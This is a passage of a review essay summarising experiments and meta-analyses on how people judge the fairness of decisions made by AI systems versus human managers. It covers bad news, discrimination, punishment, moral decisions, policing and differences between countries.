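Workers under this AI found their evaluations as fair, on average, as workers under human managers did, and they stayed as motivated. But under a human manager, workers felt much more fairly treated when the rating matched or exceeded their opinion of themselves than when it fell short. Under the rule-based AI, that difference was less than half as large. When a human gave the ratings after seeing the same AI's recommendations, workers' sense of fairness again depended strongly on the rating.

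Dong and colleagues attribute this to a weaker emotional response, because people are less likely to see disrespect in a rating that nobody chose to give. Lee made a similar prediction in 2016 and had to abandon it. The experiment supports Dong's explanation only indirectly, since the workers rated fairness and motivation, not anger or hurt. They also could not talk to one another, so nobody under the AI could find out that workers with human managers were earning more.

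Workers reacted less calmly to the second AI, which had learned to rate players from people's assessments of gameplay videos and paid only 11 cents a round. They thought it less fair than a human manager, and their motivation fell. Dong and colleagues can't tell whether workers were reacting to the deeper pay cut or to the way the system judged them.

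## When the absence of emotion counts in the algorithm's favour

A disappointing rating reduced the Minecraft players' sense of fairness less when it came from a rule-based AI than when it came from a human manager. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, looked for the same pattern in six experiments with 2,794 people. They expected people to accept good news from anyone, but to ask whether the decider was biased when the news was bad. They therefore expected an AI to have an advantage in delivering bad news, because people see emotion as a major source of bias and believe that machines have no emotions.

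### Losing a bonus or a job

In the first experiment, 177 students at a university in Asia imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over credit for a project. Either a human-resources manager with ten years' experience or an AI trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. The students rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decider was, on scales from 1 to 7. Those who lost the dispute rated the AI 0.72 points higher than the manager. Ratings from those who won did not differ reliably between the two.

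The second experiment concerned a dispute over a bonus payment and used 421 American online workers. Losers again rated the AI as fairer than the manager, by 0.53 points. Winners rated the manager 0.31 points higher, a gap that could be due to chance. Losing lowered the manager's perceived fairness by 2.35 points and the AI's by only 1.51.

Participants also rated how acceptable the decision was. Choi and Chao used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate rating, in this case fairness. Their figures imply that, among people who lost the bonus, seeming fairer raised the acceptability of the AI's decision by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

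Two more experiments used a harsher story, in which a transport company employee causes a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. Either an AI or a manager imposes no penalty, a three-month suspension or dismissal. Choi and Chao tested this with 248 Americans, then ran a preregistered repeat with 638 people who lived mostly in Europe and Africa. In both samples, participants dismissed by the AI saw the decider as fairer than those dismissed by the manager did, and this made them more willing to accept the decision and stay committed to the company. The effects were smaller in the repeat. For acceptance, the part of the AI's advantage that came from fairness was higher for dismissal than its average across the three penalties, by 0.48 points in the American sample and 0.29 points in the second.

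The AI had no reliable advantage in either sample when the decision was a suspension, so its lead doesn't simply grow as the news gets worse. Participants may have thought a speeding driver deserved a suspension, and so had little reason to suspect anyone of bias.

### Unemotional or objective

People might trust an AI after bad news because it seems to lack feelings or because it seems to stick to facts. Choi and Chao tried to separate these explanations with a real, though minor, decision. They asked 218 students to click on dots that appeared on a screen, and told them that either an AI or a research assistant would assess their practice round. Every student then heard that their practice was unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more rounds before the final one. Afterwards, the students rated how objective, unemotional and fair the assessor was.

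The students rated the AI as fairer than the research assistant, and those who thought their assessor fairer scored higher in the final round, after allowing for differences in the first. The analysis supported the explanation that the AI seemed fairer because it seemed unemotional, and that this led to better scores. It found no significant evidence that seeming objective led to better scores.

This is the most direct evidence that people can count a lack of emotion in a decider's favour. However, the students rated the assessor after the final round, so those who had just done well may have rated the person or program that ordered the extra practice more kindly. Choi and Chao also did not vary how emotional the AI seemed. A cleaner test would describe one AI as having emotions and another as having none, and have both deliver the same bad news.

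### A reminder that AI can be biased

In the last experiment, Choi and Chao denied the bonus to all 1,208 participants and analysed the answers of the 1,092 who passed their checks. One group read that a manager had decided and another that an AI had. A third group also read that algorithms learn from past human decisions and can therefore copy managers' biases. The manager and the AI relied on the same company manuals, whereas the AI in the earlier bonus story used ten years of personnel data.

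The AI's lead over the manager was about 0.29 points without the warning and 0.16 points with it, so the warning seems to have removed nearly half of the lead. Choi and Chao report that the warned group's ratings of the AI did not differ from ratings of the manager or of the AI without a warning. They base both claims on the same coefficient of 0.01. Because of how they coded the groups, this coefficient is the difference between the warned group and the average of all three groups, so it does not directly test either comparison. The remaining gap of 0.16 points is too small for an experiment of this size to confirm or rule out.

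Even without the warning, the AI's lead was only about half as large as in the earlier bonus experiment, with a *d* of roughly 0.2. Some of its earlier advantage may therefore have come from the data it had rather than from its lack of feeling.

### Good news and bad news

Two earlier teams had compared reactions to good and bad news. In the ten studies in *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022), people applied for something, such as a loan or club membership, and were accepted or rejected by an algorithm or a human. Accepted applicants reacted less positively when an algorithm had chosen them, while rejected applicants reacted much the same way to either. Yalcin and colleagues argue that people find it easier to credit their own merits when a human approves them than when an algorithm does. Rejected applicants can easily blame something other than themselves, whoever decided.

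Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023), in *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human*, found that when an offer was worse than customers had expected, they were more satisfied and more likely to buy if an AI delivered it. When the offer was better than expected, they responded more warmly to a human. Garvey and colleagues attribute both results to perceived intentions. Customers didn't suspect the AI of greed when the price was high, or credit it with generosity when the price was low.

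| Study | Good news | Bad news | Proposed reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yalcin and colleagues | Better from a human | Little difference | People take more credit for a human's approval |
| Garvey and colleagues | Better from a human | Better from an AI | An AI seems neither generous nor selfish |
| Choi and Chao | No reliable difference | Better from an AI | An AI seems unemotional, so it seems fair |

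In all three studies, people respond relatively better to a human when the news is good and to an AI when it is bad. Their reactions to an algorithm depend less on whether the result is welcome. Yalcin and colleagues find that people respond about equally to the two after rejections, whereas Choi and Chao find this after favourable decisions.

Choi and Chao suggest that the difference lies in what people had at stake. Club applicants could gain something new, so they care who accepts them, while employees in a dispute could lose standing or income, so they care who rules against them. This explanation fits the dismissal story but fits the bonus story less well, because an employee denied a bonus misses a gain and loses nothing they already had.

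Another possibility is that the teams measured different things. Choi and Chao asked about the decider's fairness and impartiality, and someone who wins has no reason to complain about either. Yalcin and colleagues measured how positively people reacted, which includes any pleasure in being chosen. A successful applicant may think the algorithm was fair and still feel less flattered than if a person had picked them. The factory worker in Lee's 2018 experiment, whose manager "has faith in him", would be in that position if an algorithm had given him the task.

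### Expecting prejudice or embarrassment

People who have reason to fear a human's feelings are also interested in an unfeeling decider before any decision is made. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey cited by Choi and Chao, 54 percent of Americans who saw racial bias in hiring and performance reviews as a problem thought that more use of AI would make things fairer, and 13 percent thought it would make them worse.

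In experiments that Arthur Jago and Kristin Laurin published in 2022, participants assumed that algorithms were more accurate and less emotional than people, and were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they expected discrimination. This preference disappeared once they learned that developers train algorithms on earlier human judgements. When someone has to allocate scarce resources, however, people tend to see AI as more impartial than humans but still prefer a human to decide, unless something reminds them of human bias.

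In *Robots do not judge* (2023), Jana Holthöwer and Jenny van Doorn studied embarrassing purchases, such as medication for a sexually transmitted disease. Customers felt less judged by a robot than by a human assistant and preferred the robot for these purchases. A very humanlike robot lost some of this advantage, because customers felt it might judge them too.

The same relief can make people more open. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues had people talk about their health with an animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed a computer controlled the interviewer, and others believed a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and showed their sadness more openly.

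These participants wanted to avoid particular feelings that a listener might have about them, such as contempt or disgust, rather than emotion in general. Many of them might have preferred a person they could rely on to be kind, had anyone offered them one.

### Enforcing rules that someone else has made

People are generally reluctant to let machines make moral decisions. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, argue that this reluctance concerns choosing what is right, and that people feel differently about moral compliance, where an AI only enforces a rule. For example, suppose a clothing company commits to international standards that forbid forced labour. An AI that checks suppliers' records against those standards applies a rule people have already agreed on, rather than deciding whether forced labour is wrong.

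In five studies, Nyilasy and colleagues found that people evaluated an AI compliance officer more positively than a human one because they did not suspect the AI of ulterior motives. A human might overlook a violation to please the sales department, protect a friend or keep a bonus, but participants did not think an AI wanted any of these things.

In the research that Nyilasy and colleagues review, however, people tend to think that making a moral choice requires compassion and a human mind. They dislike, for instance, the idea of a self-driving car choosing whose lives to save in an accident. Enforcing a rule and making a moral choice are harder to tell apart in practice than in a short story. If an inspection finds a fifteen-year-old helping in a relative's workshop after school, somebody has to decide whether this counts as child labour, and an AI that enforces the rule will in effect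 be making a moral choice.

The advantage that Nyilasy and colleagues describe also comes from a lack of self-interest, which isn't the same as a lack of emotion, since a corrupt official can be calm. People seem to link the two because they think only beings with feelings want money or status. However, the company that buys the AI still has motives, and it chooses which suppliers the AI checks and what happens after the AI reports a violation.

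### The outrage deficit

People who believe that an algorithm has no malice may also be slower to get angry when it does harm. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies, published in 2023 as *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. They based their scenarios on a program that Amazon built to screen job applications. It marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and Amazon scrapped it.

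In the main version of the story, an audit finds that a technology company called AeonTech hires almost no female engineers, because whoever screens the applications gives women lower ratings. Some participants read that the screener is a human-resources specialist, and others that it is a self-learning algorithm. In one study, 770 Americans rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination on scales from 0 to 100. The average was 73 for the human and 61 for the algorithm (*d* = 0.42), so a randomly chosen reader of the human version would be angrier than a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version about 62 percent of the time. Bigman and colleagues call this gap the algorithmic outrage deficit, though people were still clearly angry at the algorithm.

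The gap appeared in stories about race and age discrimination as well as gender. Its size was *d* = 0.80 in a sample of 122 people and 0.26 in a quasi-representative British sample of about 1,500. In two of the main studies, a significant difference emerged only after Bigman and colleagues added more participants to the first batch. The typical effect is therefore probably closer to 0.26 than to 0.80.

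### Motive as the cause

Bigman and colleagues attribute the deficit to the motive people see behind the act. Participants rated how strongly they believed that the screener was sexist, disliked women and did not want to hire them for skilled jobs. The human averaged 75 on this measure and the algorithm 59. Once the analysis controlled for these ratings, there was almost no difference in outrage between the human and the algorithm.

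Ratings from the same questionnaire can't prove which judgement came first, so Bigman and colleagues also varied the apparent motive. They gave each of 783 people one of four stories about a biased hiring decision. In one, the decider was a man called Mr. Davie. In the other three, it was a program called CompNet, with either no information about its maker, a maker known for treating women badly, or a maker that women had founded and that paid everyone equally. They measured outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

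| Decider | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mr. Davie | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| CompNet, from a sexist firm | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| CompNet, maker not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| CompNet, from an egalitarian firm | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The outrage deficit disappeared when participants could trace the bias to sexist programmers. This is good evidence that motive matters, though some of the anger may have been directed at the sexist firm, as Bigman and colleagues acknowledge.

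Another experiment supports the explanation less well. Some participants read that the algorithm was like a person who forms tastes and opinions about applicants, and others read that it was a mathematical tool. Those who read the humanlike description rated the algorithm as more prejudiced (60 compared with 46 on the 100-point scale), but the two groups were equally outraged. Bigman and colleagues suggest that a humanlike description makes people both more suspicious and more forgiving, and that these reactions cancelled out. The result is also a reason for caution about Choi and Chao's mediation analyses, because an AI can be judged better on one factor, such as fairness, while something else about it pushes people's final reaction in the opposite direction.

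Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI tended to be less outraged by the algorithm, though this trend fell just short of statistical significance. They may have been more likely to see a biased program as a technical fault.

Dolan (2026), in *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer*, reports research in which people were less outraged when an AI denied loans to minority applicants than when a human did. They became even more forgiving when they learned how the algorithm had picked up its bias from historical data.

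Choi and Chao's participants thought slightly worse of the AI after reading much the same explanation. The two results are compatible, because judging a decider to be biased is different from being angry with it. Someone who learns that a program copied old lending decisions has reason to think its decisions are unfair, but also that nobody intended the harm. A bank that honestly explains where the bias came from may therefore calm the public without making its lending any fairer.

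### Less blame, less praise and less liability

The deficit also affects what people think of the company. In one study by Bigman and colleagues, people judged a company less harshly when its algorithm had discriminated against women than when its human screener had. But when the screening had led to unusually high numbers of women, people gave the company less credit if an algorithm was responsible. Its positive rating was 42 out of 100, compared with 51 for a company with a human screener. Garvey and colleagues found the same with customers, who blamed an AI less than a person for a bad offer and thanked it less for a good one.

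In the last study, 225 men from the United States and Canada read the AeonTech story and then learned that rejected female applicants were suing under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the American law against discrimination at work. They also read that this type of claim required proof of discriminatory intent. They rated the company's liability at 67 out of 100 when the human specialist had discriminated and at 49 when the algorithm had (*d* = 0.61). Perceived prejudice again accounted for most of the difference.

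The participants may have applied the test correctly. If the law requires intent and an algorithm has none, the company looks less guilty unless somebody there knew about the bias and tolerated it. American law also allows some claims without proof of intent when a practice harms one group disproportionately, but Bigman and colleagues did not ask about those. They included only men because they wanted the views of people unaffected by the discrimination. In the British sample, the deficit was smaller among women than among men and fell just short of significance, so people who suffer the discrimination may be less willing to excuse the algorithm. Bigman and colleagues regard this result as exploratory.

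They do not call the deficit in outrage irrational, since an algorithm may be less prejudiced than a person and easier to correct. They worry about it because outrage moves people to complain, boycott and organise. A company whose program discriminates against thousands of applicants may face less of this pressure than one whose manager discriminates against a few hundred.

### Refusing a computer's offer

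Anger matters more when people act on it, and the Ultimatum Game is the standard way to find out what they will give up to do so. Players can refuse an unfair split only by losing their own share. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003), Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned the brains of nineteen people as they responded to proposed splits of ten dollars. Some offers appeared to come from a human partner and others from a computer, but the researchers had set them all in advance so that both were equally generous.

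Everyone accepted the even splits. Participants refused offers of one or two dollars more often when they thought a person had made them than when the offers came from a computer. The anterior insula, a part of the brain that is also active in pain and disgust, responded more strongly to unfair offers from people. Sanfey and colleagues concluded that an unfair split provokes more emotion when it comes from a person than when it comes from a machine. This fits the outrage deficit well. Refusing a low offer costs the player money, so the result is stronger evidence than a rating on a scale would be.

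### Paying to punish a machine

Recent evidence on punishment is more mixed. As Bigman and colleagues would predict, Xu, Yu and Peng (2022) found in *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination* that people had less desire to punish an algorithm that discriminated than a human who did, and that this desire grew as the algorithm seemed more humanlike.

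Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, reports a different result from experiments with more than 6,000 participants, published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. People became as angry at an unfair machine as at an unfair human, and they retaliated as often, at a cost to themselves. The experiments gave mixed evidence on whether punishing the machine brought the same sense of closure.

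These are almost certainly the experiments in Eng and Yam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*. The publisher and central findings are the same. Their first study found that people consider machines capable of wrongdoing and punish them for it. In the next, people felt less satisfied that justice had been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a human. Two further studies replicated only some of the findings. Eng and Yam conclude that punishing machines does not consistently restore a sense of justice.

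Researchers tested two reasons why punishing a machine might not make people feel that justice has been done. Punishment can be a form of communication, in which the offender learns that they did wrong and shows that they understand, or retribution, in which the offender suffers for what they did. A machine seems unable to understand its wrongdoing or suffer for it. Dolan reports that people felt more strongly that justice had been done when the machine responded to the punishment, for instance by sounding hurt or promising fairer offers in future.

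A machine that sounds hurt is only displaying an emotion, and a company could program that display without changing how the machine behaves. A promise of fairer offers helps the victim more, provided the next offers are fairer.

People seem partly aware that punishing a machine achieves little. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues asked 3,559 people about holding automated agents legally responsible. Respondents wanted to punish the agents, although they did not think the agents had mental states and doubted that punishment would deter anyone or serve as retribution. They were also unwilling to let the agents own assets, which a machine would need to pay a fine.

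### Why the results on punishment differ

Sanfey's volunteers treated computers more leniently than people, but the participants in the 2026 experiments did not. The volunteers in 2003 probably pictured a program producing numbers, whereas people in the 2020s may picture a system that plans and makes choices, which would give them more reason to hold it responsible. Consistent with this, Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022) found in *When your boss is a robot* that workers were more spiteful towards robot supervisors that seemed more human. The results may also differ because Sanfey's sample was very small, and because each volunteer met both kinds of partner in the same session, which may have drawn attention to the difference between them.

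The kind of unfairness probably matters too. When a company hires almost no women, how wrong it looks depends on the reason. If the screener dislikes women, it is sexism, but if a program has learned a bad pattern, it may look like a mistake. The reason also matters when the employee in Choi and Chao's story loses a bonus, because the rival may have deserved it, and people who believe the decider was impartial have reason to think so. When someone keeps nine dollars out of ten, though, the split is unfair whatever the reason, so a lack of malice excuses less.

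This would explain why people forgive a machine for an ambiguous decision and punish it for an obviously unfair one. It doesn't explain Sanfey's result, where the split was just as obviously unfair and people still punished the computer less than a human. An experiment could settle this by having the same human and AI deciders make both obviously unfair decisions and decisions whose fairness depends on the motive.

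### One attribute, opposite effects

Lee's participants thought it was unfair for an algorithm to evaluate Jayln, and Newman's participants thought an algorithm would reduce an employee to a number. Choi and Chao's participants thought an AI that had just dismissed them was fairer than a manager who did the same. All three groups apparently thought the machine lacked the same human qualities.

Part of the explanation is that the researchers asked different questions. Two of Choi and Chao's three fairness questions were about bias and impartiality, areas where people already think machines do well. Newman and colleagues asked whether the whole process was fair and whether it considered the person's circumstances. Someone can believe both that an algorithm has no favourites and that it overlooks a family illness, so the score depends on which belief the question is about. Choi and Chao's stories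 also made the second belief less likely, because in most of them the AI considered the employee's earlier behaviour at work.

The timing of the question also matters. Lee asked for ratings before anyone in the story had received bad news, when people wonder whether the decider will notice a candidate's strengths. A decider without feelings seems likely to miss them. After a rejection, people wonder whether the decider had something against them, which seems less likely if it has no feelings.

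In an experiment by Bigman and colleagues, 458 Americans first read only that AeonTech used either an algorithm or a human specialist to screen applications. They rated the algorithm less acceptable for the job than the human (57 out of 100 compared with 73) and were more outraged at the company that used it (24 compared with 11). Then they learned that the screener had discriminated against women. Outrage rose by about 49 points when the screener was human and by 41 when it was an algorithm, and the final scores of 60 and 65 did not differ reliably. The algorithm's lack of feeling seems to have counted against it at first and to have softened the reaction once it had done harm. However, the outrage scores before and after the news may not measure quite the same thing, since the early anger was probably about using an algorithm at all and the later anger about sexism.

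The outcome people fear also depends on who they are. Human feeling includes sympathy and curiosity as well as dislike, envy and prejudice, and a machine seems to lack all of them. When an algorithm replaces the interviewer, an applicant with an unusual career who usually makes a good impression may be worse off, while one whom interviewers have often treated with suspicion may be better off. The two may agree about what the algorithm is like and still disagree about whether it is fair, because they expect different treatment from the human it replaces.

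If this is right, making an AI seem more emotional would help in some cases and make things worse in others. Choi and Chao suggest that an AI that delivers bad news with empathy might lose its reputation for impartiality, so people would react worse. They expect the opposite in mediation, where the mediator has to understand both sides' emotions to bring them together. They have not tested either prediction. The experiments on punishment complicate this further, because people were more satisfied when the machine sounded hurt. An employer whose AI dismisses people might therefore do best with a system that seems unemotional while it decides and emotional when someone complains, although employees who noticed the change would have good reason to distrust how it behaved in both cases.

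## How reactions differ by task, stakes, country and year

Whether people resent or trust an unfeeling decision-maker depends on the setting. A single experiment covers only a few settings, while meta-analyses cover many more, from restaurant service to cancer diagnosis. Three large meta-analyses appeared in 2025.

*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, pools 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It includes Lee's workplace stories, Newman's experiments on reductionism and Longoni's on medical care. Qin and colleagues predict that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than a human at the task and the task does not seem to need personal treatment, meaning attention to the particular person concerned.

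The pooled experiments covered 93 kinds of decision. To test the prediction, coders rated how capable AI seemed at each kind of decision and how much personal treatment the decision seemed to need, and the researchers checked whether these ratings predicted the experimental results. A positive *d* means that people preferred the AI. Where AI seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, *d* was 0.27. In all other settings combined, it was −0.50. The chance that a randomly chosen rating of the AI is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human is therefore roughly 58 percent in the favourable settings and 36 percent in the rest.

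### Four decisions in a table

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* divides the decisions at the median rating on each question and gives a separate average for each combination of answers. Three of the example decisions below come from MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Each number is the average for all the decisions in a cell, not the result for the example.

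| | Little need for personal treatment | Personal treatment needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI seems more capable | Forecasting a product's sales (*d* = 0.20) | Diagnosing skin cancer (*d* = −0.36) |
| AI seems less capable | Running an experiment on human participants (*d* = −0.70) | Therapy (*d* = −0.40) |

A sales forecast depends on a lot of data and not on anyone's personal circumstances, so people are happy to leave it to a program. AI can diagnose skin cancer at least as well as doctors, but patients feel that their case needs individual attention. Running an experiment needs little individual attention, but AI has not yet been shown to be able to do it. Therapy is a less certain example. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists it among the tasks where people want someone to recognise their circumstances, and most people presumably also think that a human does it better.

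The need for personal treatment lowers people's preference for AI only where AI seems more capable (the top row). Where AI seems less capable (the bottom row), people already have a reason to prefer the human, and impersonal tasks score lower than personal ones. A few extreme studies may partly explain that lower score. A second analysis, which leaves out eight outliers but also divides the decisions differently, gives −0.47 for impersonal tasks where AI seems less capable. Both analyses give a positive score for impersonal tasks where AI seems more capable.

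These averages do not reliably predict the result of any one study. Qin and colleagues estimate that 80 percent of new studies in the favourable cell would produce a *d* between −0.26 and 0.66, so a fair number would find that people prefer the human.

The ratings also come from coders, who had no stake in the decisions. According to MIT Sloan's article, a recruiter may consider ranking résumés an impersonal job that AI does well, while the applicants consider it very personal. One rating per decision can't represent both views. Coders may also have rated a task as needing personal treatment partly because they would dislike having a machine do it, which would make the theory look more successful than it is.

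### What personal treatment has to do with emotion

MIT Sloan's article describes the second question as whether a task requires "human sensitivity or a personalized approach", but sensitivity and personalization are different things. Lu's own explanation is about being seen as an individual, which is also the concern behind uniqueness neglect. Seeing someone as an individual does not require the decision-maker to have feelings.

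Qin and colleagues also tested emotion directly and found that whether a task was emotional made almost no difference once they took AI's perceived capability into account. Thirteen coders rated how much each of the 93 decisions involved emotions, from 1 to 6. Among decisions where AI seemed capable, *d* was 0.07 for the less emotional ones and 0.18 for the more emotional ones. Where AI seemed less capable, *d* was −0.53 and −0.50.

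The researchers found the opposite when they replaced capability with how much logical reasoning a task needs. People resisted AI more for reasoning tasks that also involved emotion (−0.40) than for those that did not (−0.17), though this difference was only just statistically significant.

These ratings are evidence against the common assumption that people reject machines wherever feelings are involved. They are weaker evidence about whether people want a decision-maker who has feelings, because the coders rated whether a decision involved anyone's emotions, not just the decision-maker's. For example, a cancer diagnosis frightens the patient, who may still want accuracy from the doctor more than sympathy.

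In this analysis, Qin and colleagues treated emotion only as a property of the task. They sorted the experiments' outcomes into attitudes and behaviour, with no separate category for what participants felt.

### A small average aversion

The second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), does include emotion as an outcome. It pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a small average preference for humans (*d* = −0.21). The team's statistical output, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives separate averages for three kinds of response: −0.31 for affective responses (those concerning feelings), −0.22 for behaviour, and −0.11 for cognitive responses, such as judgements of competence. The gap between affective and cognitive responses is too large to put down to chance, so people feel worse about AI than their opinion of its abilities would suggest.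 Marketing researchers usually use "affective" broadly, to include liking and comfort, so the affective figure doesn't necessarily reflect strong emotions such as anger.

The average also varies a great deal between areas of life.

| Area | Average *d* | Number of effect sizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations and management | −0.12 | 167 |
| Entertainment and lifestyle | −0.18 | 81 |
| Healthcare | −0.19 | 55 |
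| Investing and finance | −0.26 | 60 |
| Social welfare | −0.40 | 15 |
| Law and public safety | −0.45 | 28 |
| Transport | −0.80 | 7 |

The transport figure is based on only seven results. The figures for law and social welfare are more interesting, because there an official decides about a citizen who can't go elsewhere.

Reactions also depend on the label researchers give the machine. People responded about equally to "algorithms", "assistants" and "systems", with averages between −0.17 and −0.24, but much worse to robots, at −0.83. Qin and colleagues found the opposite, that people appreciate AI more when it is a physical robot. The label result comes from only 13 effect sizes, and the robots in the two collections may have done different jobs. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) uses restaurant service robots as its example of a machine people like. Neither result supports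 a general claim about robots until someone compares the same robot across several jobs.

Reactions also depend on whom the AI is compared with. AI scored −0.27 against experts and 0.01 against non-experts, which means people had no preference between AI and non-experts. The preference for humans over algorithms is therefore mostly a preference for doctors, managers and other professionals.

Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance is often an artefact of how researchers study it, and that it shrinks as experiments come closer to real life. Their results give this only modest support. Aversion was twice as strong when the same participants rated both the human and the AI (−0.38) as when each participant rated only one (−0.19), a statistically reliable difference. Comparing the two may prompt people to think about what the machine lacks. Aversion was also weaker in experiments with money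 at stake (−0.16) than in the others (−0.22), but it was stronger in field settings (−0.25) than elsewhere (−0.21), contrary to their argument. Either of these last two gaps could be due to chance.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found an even smaller average effect, *d* = −0.15, from 287 effect sizes and 119,358 people. They also estimated the influence of each feature with the others held constant. The effect was 0.48 higher when participants saw the AI as more capable than a human, 0.34 lower when the AI carried out decisions itself instead of advising, and 0.38 lower when it had humanlike looks or language. The last figure gives designers reason to doubt that a friendly face will make people accept a machine, though Zehnle and colleagues found no reliable effect of humanlike features in either direction.

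Li and colleagues combined feelings and opinions into one measure of attitude, so their analysis does not measure emotion separately. The three teams also drew on much of the same literature, so their agreement that the average aversion is small is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The small average also conceals large differences between studies. Zehnle and colleagues estimate that a typical new study could produce almost any result between −1.20 and 0.78.

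### High stakes

The meta-analyses provide only weak evidence that resistance to AI grows with the importance of the decision. Zehnle and colleagues estimated aversion at −0.28 for decisions with serious consequences and −0.17 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and colleagues found no reliable effect of whether a decision could harm people other than the user.

Stakes may matter more when the person has to act. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* describes another meta-analysis, which found that people who had to decide whether to follow advice clearly preferred human advice, while people who only evaluated it rated AI advice as equally good. People were more likely to adopt a health plan that a human had recommended, because they saw the human as more empathetic and trustworthy. Vignette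 experiments, in which participants only give ratings, could therefore understate how much people prefer human advisers when something depends on the choice.

### Moral decisions

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), the psychologists Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of driving, legal, medical and military decisions. Participants preferred humans to make these decisions, even when the machine's decision turned out well. The preference weakened but did not disappear when the machine only gave advice, or when participants thought of it as more expert or more able to feel. Bigman and Gray concluded that people think machines can neither fully think nor fully feel, and that moral decisions need both.

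Their participants answered before language models became part of ordinary life. Later evidence supports the pattern but suggests it is weaker than the title implies. Li and colleagues compared tasks that involve moral judgement, such as hiring and court decisions, with tasks that do not, such as financial investment. Moral content lowered acceptance of AI by 0.20, about as much as the use of sensitive personal data did (0.23), so it is hardly an absolute barrier.

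The explanation is also open to dispute. Li and colleagues cite Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), who found that people object to AI making moral trade-offs because they expect it to look only at the total consequences. That is an objection to the machine's principles, and people would also raise it against a human administrator who closed a small hospital because the figures favoured a larger one. People may believe that a machine reasons this way because it has no feelings, as some have concluded about Damasio's patients, or simply because computers calculate.

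### A street search and a crime hotspot

Police work combines high stakes with moral judgement. In November 2020, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues tested how 642 UK residents reacted to algorithms in policing (*Artificial fairness*, 2021). A few months earlier, an algorithm had caused a public outcry in Britain. It had calculated English school-leavers' exam results, and almost 40 percent of them were lower than teachers had predicted. After the outcry, the authorities used the teachers' predictions instead.

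Participants read one of two stories. In the first, a sergeant sees men behaving suspiciously and decides whether to stop and search them. In the second, an inspector decides whether to send extra officers to a crime hotspot, leaving fewer for other areas. The officer relied either on knowledge and experience or on a new algorithm. In half the versions the decision worked: the officers found items that could be used in a crime, or crime in the area fell by 16 percent. In the other half, the officers found nothing or crime stayed the same.

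Whether the decision succeeded affected trust more than whether an officer or an algorithm made it. The published averages imply a *d* of about 0.57 between successful and unsuccessful decisions, and about 0.37 between the officer's judgement and the algorithm. Successful decisions were also rated as fairer and less biased (*d* of about 0.28), but these ratings showed no reliable overall difference between officer and algorithm. The paper's abstract reports that people found the algorithm's decisions less fair, but this was true only in the hotspot story.

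Hobson and colleagues had expected success to matter more for the algorithm than for the officer, because people have less reason to give an algorithm the benefit of the doubt, but it mattered equally for both. A good result therefore did not remove the algorithm's disadvantage, as Bigman and Gray had also found, but it raised trust more than replacing the algorithm with an experienced officer did.

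In the street search story, participants trusted the officer and the algorithm equally, and thought the algorithm slightly fairer. In the hotspot story, they trusted the officer much more (*d* ≈ 0.77). Qin's framework seems to predict the opposite, since searching a particular man is much more personal than deciding where to send patrols.

Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public has less faith in an officer's instinct in stop and search because it knows about racial bias there. They also suggest that people may consider a decision about a whole neighbourhood more serious. They measured neither belief, so both explanations are guesses. The first fits wider evidence that people who expect prejudice from a human are more open to a machine making the decision.

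The design probably softened the reactions, because the officer carried out the decision in every version and participants rated how the officer had handled it.

### Differences between countries

Most effect sizes with a known region in Zehnle's collection come from the Americas (167), with 53 from Europe and 34 from Asia. The region is missing for the other 186. Average aversion did not differ reliably between the three regions, but there were so few Asian results that a real difference could easily have been missed. Li and colleagues found slightly higher acceptance, by 0.19, in English-speaking countries.

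Qin and colleagues compared national statistics and found that people appreciated AI more in countries with low unemployment, which Lu attributes to less fear of being replaced. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and more internet use. Within Switzerland, however, people with university degrees accept AI decisions more than other people do. Both findings can hold, because countries with more education also differ in many other ways. They may have more trustworthy courts and hospitals, for instance, which would give people less reason to want AI instead.

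Mengchen Dong and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries for *Fears about artificial intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (2024). They asked how much people would fear AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. People also rated how much each job needs traits such as warmth or fairness, and how far AI could have them. Fear was higher where people saw a larger gap between the traits a job needs and those AI could have. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China.

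This is the closest any of the cross-national work comes to studying feeling. Warmth is one trait among several, so a person who fears an AI judge might think it lacks warmth, fairness or competence. Countries can also differ both in what people expect of a judge and in what they think machines can do. A campaign to convince people that AI is competent would do little to reduce fear in a country where the public mainly wants judges to be merciful. However, the ratings are correlated, and people who already fear AI may rate its potential lower for that reason.

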